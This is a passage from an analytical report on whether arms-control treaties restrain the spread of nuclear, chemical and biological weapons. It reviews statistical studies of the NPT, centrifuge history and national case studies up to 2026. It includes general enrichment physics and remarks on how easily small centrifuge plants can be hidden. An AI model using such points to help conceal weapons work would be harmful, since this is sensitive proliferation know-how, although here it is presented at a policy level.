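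Foreign help differs from steel production because other governments can impose a barrier by refusing it. Ten of Kroenig's twelve recipients first received sensitive help after the NPT came into force in 1970, so the treaty did not stop the trade. But in eight of those ten cases, the first supplier was France, China or Pakistan, none of which belonged to the treaty at the time. Only Iraq and Brazil got their first help from treaty members, Italy and West Germany respectively. This suggests that membership restrained suppliers, although these governments also differed in other ways, and the treaty allows members to sell reprocessing plants for peaceful use under inspection.

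The effect of civilian nuclear technology is more disputed. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that peaceful nuclear cooperation makes the recipient more likely to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) takes the opposite view. Kroenig found that countries that had received foreign help with research and power reactors were, if anything, less likely to acquire weapons. He suggests that the NPT's bargain, which offers countries peaceful technology in return for giving up the bomb, may be working.

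Fuhrmann's earlier doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, reports that states pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that states which had legally renounced the bomb were less likely to. Weapons programmes may therefore attract civilian help, so a link between the two doesn't show that the help caused the programme. The second finding is some evidence against Kroenig's suggestion, because suppliers were not giving the most help to the countries that had kept their side of the bargain.

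### Comparing treaty members with non-members

Kroenig also added NPT membership to his models, and in every version members were less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Other researchers' results are less consistent. Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), tallied 13 quantitative studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

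The tally is weaker evidence than it looks, both for and against an effect. There have been so few weapons programmes that a study can easily miss a real effect. The 13 results are also not independent, because these researchers reuse one another's data. Kroenig, for example, took most of his control variables from Singh and Way.

A larger problem is the selection effect, since some members never wanted the bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* also describes two kinds of member that the treaty does restrain. The first is a government that was planning a weapon but joins under pressure from its allies, then finds that inspections and the threat of sanctions make the plan unworkable. The second is a government whose leaders came to power after the treaty was signed and want a bomb, but fear that expelling the inspectors would give them away. In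 the data, both look the same as members that never wanted a weapon. Asking governments about their intentions would not separate the groups, because those that want a bomb have reason to deny it.

Randomly assigning treaty membership would solve this, but nobody can do that. CSIS therefore calls the question *fundamentally unidentified*, a term the econometricians Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke use when no available data could separate the cause of interest from the factors correlated with it. More observations don't help, because they would have the same problem.

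Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to address this problem by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the NPT in each year. They then compared pairs of observations from 1970 to 2000 in which the two countries were similar on this estimate and on other measures, but only one had joined. If a country's likelihood of joining reflects how much it wants the bomb, the two countries in each pair should want it to a similar degree. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members.

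Fuhrmann and Lupu's result is the best statistical evidence that the treaty restrained anyone. To see how large a hidden difference in motive would have to be to explain it, suppose that the treaty has no effect and, using invented numbers, that eager governments pursue weapons in 10 percent of years and indifferent ones in 0.5 percent. About 65 percent of the non-members would then have to be eager, compared with 7 percent of the members they were matched with. That is a very large imbalance to remain after matching. CSIS reports that Fuhrmann and Lupu's own tests also indicate that an unmeasured factor would have to be large to reverse their finding.

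Such an imbalance is possible, though. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and all built weapons, and a government that plans to build them has a reason not to sign. If the imbalance were smaller, the treaty would still have an effect, but less than a sixfold one. The bias could also go the other way. Membership brings access to civilian nuclear technology, so some governments may have joined partly because it would help them build weapons. In that case, members wanted weapons more than they appeared to, and the treaty restrained them more than the estimate suggests.

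### Few cases, and almost no one left to compare

CSIS warns that reclassifying a few events can change a study's conclusions. Governments hide their weapons programmes, and historians disagree about when many of them began and ended. Kroenig found that his results did not depend on how he dated acquisition, but the number of cases remains a concern because his main result depended on keeping at least two of three countries in the sample.

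Forecasting would be a harder test of these models, because a model can fit the past closely and still fail on new cases. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, found too few states at any stage of proliferation in the current year to check their own model. Instead, they had it "predict" past years and compared its output with Singh and Way's classifications, which are themselves interpretations of secret programmes. The researchers acknowledge that their final models were not perfectly calibrated, meaning that the predicted probabilities did not fully match how often the events occurred.

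Comparing NPT members with non-members has become harder over time. By the treaty's fiftieth anniversary in 2020, more than 190 countries had joined and only North Korea had withdrawn. The countries outside were India, Israel, Pakistan, North Korea and South Sudan. All of them have nuclear weapons except South Sudan, which became independent only in 2011 and has been at war for much of its existence. Researchers therefore cannot match a member such as Sweden or Brazil with a similar country outside the treaty. Most of the statistical evidence about membership comes from the treaty's first few decades, when many states capable of building nuclear weapons had yet to join.

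Another approach is to compare what happened with what people expected. In 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 to 25 in the 1970s. There are now nine, by CSIS's count. But Kennedy was arguing for a nuclear test ban at the time, and his warning doesn't show what would have happened without treaties. He may have overestimated how many governments wanted the bomb.

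Comparing NPT members with non-members can also miss the treaty's wider effects. If the treaty reassures countries about their neighbours, it may restrain some that never joined, in which case the comparison understates its effect. Simmons (2010), in the research review *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, similarly notes that countries may adopt a treaty's norms without ratifying it. Kaplow (2013) proposes that news about other members' compliance affects whether a state itself complies. A model that treats each country as a separate case would miss this influence.

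### Treaties in other fields

Simmons finds the selection problem in almost every study of how treaties influence states, not only in those on nuclear weapons, and calls the available remedies "highly imperfect". The largest attempt to combine such studies is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). In an account for Democracy Without Borders, Steven Hoffman says his team spent ten years on the project, searching 11 databases and going through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. The team then pooled the results of the 82 better ones.

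Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for trade and finance treaties, which consistently had positive results. That fits the trade model of Downs and colleagues, in which a cheated country can raise its own tariffs again. If a neighbour breaks a weapons treaty, the equivalent response is to build the weapon, which may take years and leave both countries worse off.

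The average result is a weak guide to arms control. Even if the review had included all 13 NPT studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu counted, they would have made up less than 6 percent of its evidence. Researchers also can't evaluate a treaty unless its aim is measurable, and trade flows or death rates are easier to measure than the number of bombs that governments decided not to build.

Its finding on enforcement is more relevant. In a short statement of the paper's significance, Hoffman and colleagues list trade treaties, finance treaties and treaties with enforcement mechanisms as the ones that worked. In their policy brief *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman say more cautiously that such mechanisms "could" make treaties in other fields more effective. The caution is justified because governments choose a treaty's provisions as well as whether to join. They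 may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already expect to keep, or where violations are easy to see, and either would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

This research also uses "enforcement" broadly. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a 2016 plan for a related review, includes legal penalties, fines and "naming and shaming" under the term. Naming and shaming is closer to the openness that Chayes and Chayes favour than to punishment. According to the summary of Hoffman's results in *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* (2024), successful treaties seemed to work more through socialisation and changing norms than through long legal processes. A treaty with helpful "enforcement" could therefore be one that mostly embarrasses governments, and a finding that enforcement helps doesn't show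 whether embarrassment would stop a government that believed it needed a bomb.

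## Countries that tried to build nuclear weapons, and countries that could have

Each line of data in those studies summarizes a country's history, including what its government could buy, how it ran its laboratories, and why it stopped or carried on. One essential step in making a bomb became far easier between the 1940s and the 1980s, so we can also ask whether the bomb then spread faster.

### How bomb material became easier to make

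According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon is making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that explodes. A state can produce plutonium in a reactor and extract it from the used fuel, or it can enrich uranium by raising the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to about 90 percent. Nearly all the rest of natural uranium is uranium-238, which behaves the same way in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate the two by a weight difference of about 1 percent.

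During the Second World War, American engineers at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules crossed slightly more often. Engineers measure the gain from each stage by the *separation factor*, the ratio of uranium-235 to other uranium in the enriched stream divided by the same ratio in the waste stream. For gaseous diffusion it is at most 1.004. To go from natural to weapons-grade uranium, the ratio has to rise about 1,240-fold, from roughly 0.007 to 9. That would take about 1,800 stages if each one multiplied the ratio by the full 1.004, and real stages achieve less. The Oak Ridge plant had 2,892 stages and covered about 60 acres, according to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's office of scientific information.

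A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor, which pushes the heavier molecules towards the wall. Its separation factor is typically 1.2 to 1.5, so even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. Physicists proposed the method in 1919, but the wartime American centrifuges failed because they lacked reliable bearings. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, solved that problem in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, he repeated the work at the University of Virginia, which issued his report without classifying it. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

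R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, compares the two methods in a passage reproduced in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025). The Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

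The smaller plant is also easier to hide. Wood and colleagues estimate that it uses about 160 watts per square metre, much like a food services building, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant. Infrared cameras cannot pick it out, and it leaks too little gas for anyone to detect more than a few kilometres away. Cost and visibility therefore fell together, as in the invented example of a cheap, easily hidden method.

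A centrifuge plant can switch quickly to military use even if inspectors visit it regularly. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could instead enrich uranium for dozens of weapons a year. Its operators can feed the reactor-grade product back through the same machines and begin making weapons-grade uranium within days. Safeguards are meant to give other governments enough warning to intervene, but they may give very little warning of such a switch.

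### Two studies that seem to disagree

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with once-secret American and British government studies. He and his colleagues also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, as he explains in MIT News' *3 Questions*. In his account, the technical barrier was real at first but slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. He recommends that governments pay more attention to why states want the bomb.

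Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, says that 14 countries acquired centrifuges with only "a minimum of technical and human resources". In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, the former British ambassador Peter Jenkins says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Both counts come to about two-thirds of those states. Australia's programme began with two engineers.

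American officials had expected something like this. A once-secret Union Carbide study, since published by the National Security Archive, estimated that using centrifuges to make a bomb would take about five years for highly industrial countries such as Sweden, six and a half for intermediate ones such as Brazil, and about eight for non-industrial ones such as Egypt. According to the study, the non-industrial countries would need help from an advanced country and would struggle to keep the centrifuge plant secret.

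In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Hymans found that all seven countries that began a dedicated nuclear weapons programme before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten that began later had succeeded by the time he wrote, and those three took about 17 years. He blames poor management for most of the slowdown. In many of the later programmes, political leaders meddled in technical decisions, set impossible deadlines and rewarded loyalty over competence. Scientists responded by hiding problems or losing interest.

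The studies measure different achievements in different countries. Kemp includes countries such as Sweden and Italy that mastered the centrifuge but never built a weapon. Hymans counts countries that tried to build one, and few of the best-run industrial states tried after 1970. The average programme may have got slower partly because the states most likely to succeed were no longer trying. Kemp also accepts that a state must know how to run a research programme, and thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, did not. Building a weapon is therefore still inherently difficult, but now more because of the organisation it requires than the machinery.

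Hymans's dividing line of 1970 is also the year the NPT came into force. Later programmes had to evade inspectors, work in secret and obtain parts that suppliers increasingly refused to sell. This takes time, so bad management alone cannot explain the extra ten years. Iraq supports his view, however, because it progressed slowly even though it had oil money and willing foreign suppliers for most of the 1980s.

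Jenkins accepts most of Kemp's argument about technology, but replies that the NPT already provides much of the political solution Kemp wants. He says only nine treaty members are known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work, and all but Iraq and Syria gave it up, by choice or persuasion, well short of a weapon. North Korea is hard to fit into that count because it was a member while it worked towards the bomb it later built. Jenkins thinks members value the treaty because they do not want arms races with their neighbours, and may also fear being attacked before they finish a weapon. He presents this as an impression and calls for a fuller study.

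Nuclear proliferation slowed after the NPT was concluded in 1968, even though making bomb material became much easier. Five states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1968. Carlson (2022) lists India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa as developing them between then and 1995, and North Korea followed. The rate therefore fell from one new nuclear power about every five years to one about every twelve. Many historians date Israel's first weapon to 1967, which would make the slowdown steeper. If difficulty had been the main restraint, the pace should have quickened. The slowdown could be due to the treaty, alliances or a lack of interest, and the dates alone cannot show which.

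### Barriers that suppliers agreed to build

Other governments caused some of the difficulty that later programmes faced. Documents from the National Security Archive show that the United States has had an understanding with Britain, Germany and the Netherlands since 1960 about keeping centrifuge work secret. In 1970 the three European states signed the Treaty of Almelo, under which they developed the technology together. Their industrial partners founded Urenco, a company that sells uranium enrichment services, in 1971, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*.

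The NPT forbids members to export nuclear material, or equipment made specially to process it, to states without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. In 1974 India tested a device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. In 1992, after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's programme, the group extended the rules to dual-use goods such as precision machine tools and required most customers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group now has 48 member governments, which decide by consensus and enforce the rules through their own export laws.

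When an Iraqi engineer could not buy special steel for a rotor, an international agreement was part of the reason. Kemp's claim does not cover such cases because it concerns basic centrifuges that a country can make itself. He accepts that controls still restrict high-performance centrifuges and other routes to the bomb, and that they hinder badly run programmes.

The controls were least effective at stopping the spread of knowledge and at stopping suppliers outside the agreements. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge designs while working on the Urenco project in the Netherlands. China, one of Pakistan's suppliers, joined the NPT only in 1992 and the Nuclear Suppliers Group only in 2004.

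### Pakistan, Iraq, Libya and North Korea

| Country | Position in the NPT | Main route | What most clearly slowed it | How the programme ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Never joined | Copied centrifuges | Loss of a French plutonium plant | It built weapons and tested them in 1998 |
| Iraq | Member since 1969 | Electromagnetic separation and centrifuges | An Israeli air strike, poor management | Inspectors dismantled it after the 1991 war |
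| Libya | Member since 1975 | Centrifuges from Khan's network | Weak technical institutions | It gave up the programme in 2003 |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its exit in 2003 | Plutonium from its own reactor | A freeze agreed in 1994 | It built weapons and first tested one in 2006 |

Pakistan had a strong motive, since it had lost a war to India in 1971 and then watched India test a nuclear device in 1974. France had agreed to sell it a plant for extracting plutonium, but backed out in 1978 under American pressure. This set back the plutonium route, while Khan used his contacts in Europe to buy what he needed to enrich uranium with centrifuges. The United States knew about the centrifuges and cut off aid in 1979, then restored it because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It did not cut aid again until 1990, after the Soviet withdrawal, by which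 time Pakistan probably had a weapon. Other states had detected the programme years earlier, but their penalties were too small and inconsistent to stop it.

Detection failed in Iraq as well. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq then turned to secret enrichment. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the main nuclear site at Tuwaitha, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared, while scientists in nearby buildings worked on the weapons programme. Part of that work used a wartime American method of enriching uranium with large magnets. Exporters hardly watched this method because they considered it obsolete. Wood and colleagues report that the centrifuge project began in 1987 and floundered until disaffected German engineers helped. Iraq tested a centrifuge just before the Gulf War began in January 1991.

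Iraq lost the war, and the UN Security Council forced it to admit inspectors with much wider powers, who found and dismantled the programme. The IAEA's members later drew up the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and information. Iraq shows that a member could cheat under the original inspections, and that more intrusive inspections could work when a defeated government had little choice but to accept them.

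Khan had also offered Iraq his designs, but Iraq suspected a sting and declined. Libya and Iran bought from him. Libya had a complete design and a willing supplier, and it ordered parts for thousands of centrifuges, but it never had a working enrichment plant. This is good evidence that buying equipment does not make up for weak institutions. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Muammar Qaddafi was already in secret talks with Britain and the United States, and in December he agreed to dismantle the programme. He wanted to end Libya's isolation, and the invasion of Iraq that year may also have frightened him.

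Eight years later Qaddafi was overthrown and killed in an uprising that NATO supported from the air. North Korea's government has cited his fate as a reason to keep its own weapons. A disarmament deal can thus make other governments want a bomb more if they think the leader who accepted the deal was later betrayed.

Of the four cases, North Korea comes closest to a test in which the agreement changed and the technology did not. Its reactor at Yongbyon ran on natural uranium, so it could make plutonium without an enrichment plant. In 1992, inspectors discovered that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea shut the reactor and stopped extracting plutonium, and inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment.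 That December, North Korea said it would expel the last two inspectors, according to the Nautilus Institute's *The DPRK Enrichment Program*, which warned that the country could have weapons-grade plutonium within months. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

North Korea had the same reactor and used fuel rods before and after the freeze ended, so the agreement had restrained plutonium production, although it had not prevented secret work on centrifuges. The agreement's collapse is weaker evidence about what makes a state build a weapon, because North Korea may already have decided it wanted a finished weapon when it expelled the inspectors.

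### Countries that could build a bomb and have not

A country has *latent capability* if it could build a nuclear weapon but has not. Japan has enrichment technology and about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France. By the IAEA's measure of 8 kilograms a weapon, the eight or nine tonnes held in Japan would be enough for roughly 1,000 bombs. Germany has one of Urenco's enrichment plants. Both countries have the money and the engineers, so difficulty cannot explain why they have no nuclear weapons.

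West Germany and Japan both had reasons to hold back before the NPT existed. West Germany promised in 1954 not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory, as part of the settlement that brought it into NATO. In the late 1960s, Japanese officials secretly commissioned a study of the nuclear option, which found that Japan could make a bomb but would be diplomatically isolated and no safer. Japan's low interest in the bomb therefore depended partly on how other states would react. The United States also protected both countries. Each took about six years to ratify the NPT after signing it, which suggests that they did not see the treaty as a formality.

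Japan and Germany have had both the treaty and an American guarantee, so their cases do not show which mattered more. Sweden and South Korea are more informative. Sweden belonged to no alliance and had a serious weapons project in the 1950s, but it abandoned the project in the 1960s and signed the NPT in 1968. It therefore did not need a formal guarantee to give up its project, although some Swedish officials expected American help in a war. South Korea had a guarantee but began to doubt it when the United States withdrew a division of troops in 1971. President Park Chung-hee started a weapons programme and continued it for a time even after South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975. He backed down when the United States threatened the alliance and pressed France not to sell him a plutonium plant.

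American pressure succeeded in South Korea where the treaty alone had not, because the country depended on the United States for its defence. Such pressure was much weaker on Pakistan in the 1980s, when the United States needed the Pakistani government's help. In recent years, polls have often found that about seven in ten South Koreans favour having nuclear weapons, so the government's restraint is hard to explain by a lack of public support.

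Kemp thinks most states capable of building a bomb do not urgently need one and would rather keep their economic and security ties to countries that oppose it. He also gives some credit to the norm against nuclear weapons. His emphasis on security ties fits Kroenig's estimate that a defence pact with a nuclear power lowers the risk of proliferation, though the estimate is imprecise. Alliances and pressure probably mattered most in the hardest cases, but the treaty helped make pressure possible by giving the United States an agreed rule to invoke and inspectors to check the result. It may also have weakened the motive to build weapons by reassuring Japan and South Korea about each other.

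### Iran

Iran has been a member of the NPT since 1970 but received its first centrifuge designs and parts from Khan's network in 1987. It kept the programme secret for more than 15 years. An outside group, not the IAEA, revealed it in August 2002, and inspectors then found enrichment experiments that Iran should have declared. By 2006 Iran had successfully tested a cascade of 164 centrifuges, so for the next two decades access was not the main thing keeping it from a bomb. American intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing a weapon in 2003, and in early 2025 they still believed it was not building one.

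A 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers limited Iran's uranium enrichment to 3.67 percent in exchange for relief from sanctions. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran kept to the main limits. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits the following year and reached 60 percent in 2021. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium before the deal, so a lack of technical ability cannot explain its restraint. Since the United States left first, a prior decision to break the agreement cannot explain why Iran later exceeded the limits. This makes the deal better evidence than North Korea's freeze that an agreement can restrain a capable state.

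When Israel began a twelve-day war against Iran on 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent uranium-235. The IAEA estimates that this could make up to ten weapons if enriched further. Most of the enrichment work is already done. About seven of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Ignoring losses, enriching to 60 percent removes all but about five of the other 993 atoms, and reaching 90 percent requires removing about four more.

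The United States joined the war on 22 June and bombed the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Iran's president then put into force a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, as Radio Farda's *آژانس* reports. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and began another war, in which nuclear sites were attacked again. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. On 15 November, Iran announced that inspectors cannot return to the bombed sites until the war is definitively over and Iran's conditions are met. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports both statements.

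The strikes imposed a barrier by destroying equipment, but they also ended most inspections. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had no access to other facilities. The agency said in November that it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material in peaceful use. It does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the attacks began the next day, when inspectors were due to visit. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) points out that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion, but other governments must now rely on their own intelligence to find out whether a small, hidden plant is enriching the remaining stock.

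In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, the first such referral in 20 years. Al-Ahed News, which is sympathetic to Tehran, reports in *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* that 23 of the board's 35 members voted in favour and that Russia, China and Niger voted against. Russia and China can veto any new penalty in the Security Council, so the referral may have little practical effect.

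Iranian lawmakers have introduced legislation to leave the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman, Ebrahim Rezaei, who says the treaty neither protected Iran from nuclear powers nor prevented strikes on its facilities, but that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons is unchanged. On 23 November 2026, another senior lawmaker said parliament would urgently pass an exit law once Iran's leadership decided on it, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО* (2026). Iran was therefore still a member then, although inspectors could not check most of what membership requires.

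Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was a member of the NPT, which never guaranteed its members protection from attack. No one has attacked North Korea's nuclear sites since it left the treaty and built a bomb. A government that fears a stronger enemy could conclude that it is most at risk of attack before it has a weapon, and either give up on building one or build it faster and hide the work better. It is not yet clear which of these Iran's new leaders have chosen.

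### The 2026 review conference

The dispute over Iran also dominated the treaty's latest review conference, held about every five years. Diplomats from 130 states met in New York from late April to 22 May 2026 and failed to agree on a final document. The main dispute was over a paragraph in the last draft saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats who spoke anonymously said the United States insisted on a reference to Iran, while Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its facilities. The conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, chose not to put the draft to a decision.

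*The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to this one regional issue and compares it with the failures of 2015 and 2022. But Viet said it would not be accurate to claim that everything except one paragraph had been agreed (United Nations, *UN / NUCLEAR WEAPONS NON-PROLIFERATION*). His account is more convincing because negotiators had already removed other contentious passages. The final text no longer mentioned North Korea's programme or directly urged the United States and Russia to replace New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, which had expired in February (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). Russia, China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving future reviews (Chatham House, *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away*,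 2026).

A third failure in a row to agree on a final document has less direct effect than Viet's phrase "disastrous for this regime" suggests. The treaty and its inspections do not depend on such a document, and no member left after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The conference is a better measure of whether the major powers can still act together against a violator.

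## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspections, one without

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapon, and almost every country belongs to both. Only the chemical treaty has inspectors, so comparing the two treaties' records should help show what inspections add, although the weapons also differ in important ways.

### The Soviet programme

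The Soviet Union helped draft the biological treaty, signed it in 1972 and then expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed drugs and vaccines. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, cite a defector who said the Soviet Union produced "hundreds of tons" of anthrax bacteria after signing. The figure depends on his word, but President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

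Other governments had a strong hint of the Soviet programme in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected a leak from a weapons plant, but the treaty gave it no right to send inspectors. The treaty lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. They then raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in private.

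President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the United States signed the treaty, so Eden and colleagues are wrong to say that signing it ended the American programme. Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons already deterred attackers. They also feared that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. When it signed, the United States promised to give up something it had already abandoned, which is another example of the selection effect. The treaty does not seem to have changed what either superpower did.

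Inspections might have made the Soviet Union want biological weapons less. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme. Alibek had an interest in making his own work look defensive, so his account is weak evidence about why the Soviet leadership acted as it did. But it fits the idea that a state wants a weapon less once it knows its rival has none.

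Iraq shows that inspectors can uncover a biological weapons programme, but that they may need extensive access to do it. UN inspectors had wide powers there after the 1991 war, yet they took four years to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. They succeeded partly by tracing imports that Iraq could not explain.

From 1995 to 2001, governments tried to add inspections to the biological treaty. The United States rejected the draft because it thought inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose its biodefence work and its companies' secrets. This is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which inspections reveal too much.

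Negotiators are discussing verification again. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that after a session in August 2026 they had five working days left to agree on recommendations for the treaty's 2027 review conference, with compliance and verification one of seven subjects to cover. Russia says it wants a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism, according to the news agency Interfax. The United States accuses Russia of still running an offensive programme, and Russia makes similar accusations against the United States. In 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia, and the treaty had no inspectors who could have settled the matter.

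### Chemical stockpiles and Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2023) verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of weapons after the chemical weapons treaty came into force in 1997. American workers in Kentucky destroyed the last declared munition on 7 July 2023. The treaty then had 193 members, and four countries had not joined.

Some of those weapons would have been destroyed without the treaty. In 1985, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of its older chemical weapons. Destroying the US weapons took more than 30 years, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster, so the work began before the treaty came into force. India is better evidence that the treaty had an effect. It had publicly denied having chemical weapons, then declared about 1,000 tonnes when it joined and destroyed them under inspection by 2009. It could have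 kept denying that it had them, although it may have had little use for them once it could build nuclear weapons.

Syria, by contrast, joined the treaty in 2013 under threat of American air strikes. That August, a sarin attack on Eastern Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, according to American intelligence. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government. Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* recounts that Assad denied responsibility but agreed to join the treaty and hand over his weapons. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation destroyed them.

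Assad's forces then used chemical weapons while Syria was a member of the treaty. OPCW investigators found that the Syrian air force had attacked its own people with sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the other members took away Syria's vote, the first time they had done so to any member. Inspectors also found gaps in Syria's declaration. In 2023 the OPCW said it could not regard the declaration as accurate and complete, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*.

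The inspectors were right, but could not prove it until Assad fell in December 2024. In June 2026 the new government added a production plant, two storage sites and munitions to the declaration. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. In November the OPCW's head, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that her staff had found a large quantity of undeclared weapons in May, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reports. In early November they also found what was probably equipment for making or using such weapons. Landmines and missing records are slowing the search for the rest.

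Syria's compliance followed the size of the expected penalty more closely than the chance of detection. Assad gave up most of his arsenal when he faced an immediate threat of air strikes. The later attacks were easy to detect because victims and witnesses could report them, but by then Russia was protecting him. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN and OPCW investigation, and it still disputes the findings. According to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026), Russia's ambassador told the Security Council that he had "reasonable doubts" about them and accused the OPCW of politicising its work.

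The 2013 agreement still limited the harm. The deadliest later attack, at Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killed about 90 people, far fewer than at Ghouta. The agreement also left a much smaller stockpile for looters or armed groups to find when the government collapsed.

### Why the two records are hard to compare

| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | None | The OPCW |
| Verified destruction | None under the treaty | 72,304 tonnes by July 2023 |
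| Worst known breach by a member | Secret Soviet weapons programme | Syrian attacks with sarin and chlorine |
| How other states learned of it | Mainly from defectors | From victims, witnesses and investigators |
| Response | Private diplomacy | Loss of voting rights, American-led air strikes |

These records suggest that inspections did more to establish the facts than to prevent the worst breaches. The OPCW could confirm that 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons had been destroyed, and it could report that Syria's declaration was incomplete. Nobody could make either kind of check on the Soviet biological programme. Neither treaty, however, stopped a determined government from cheating.

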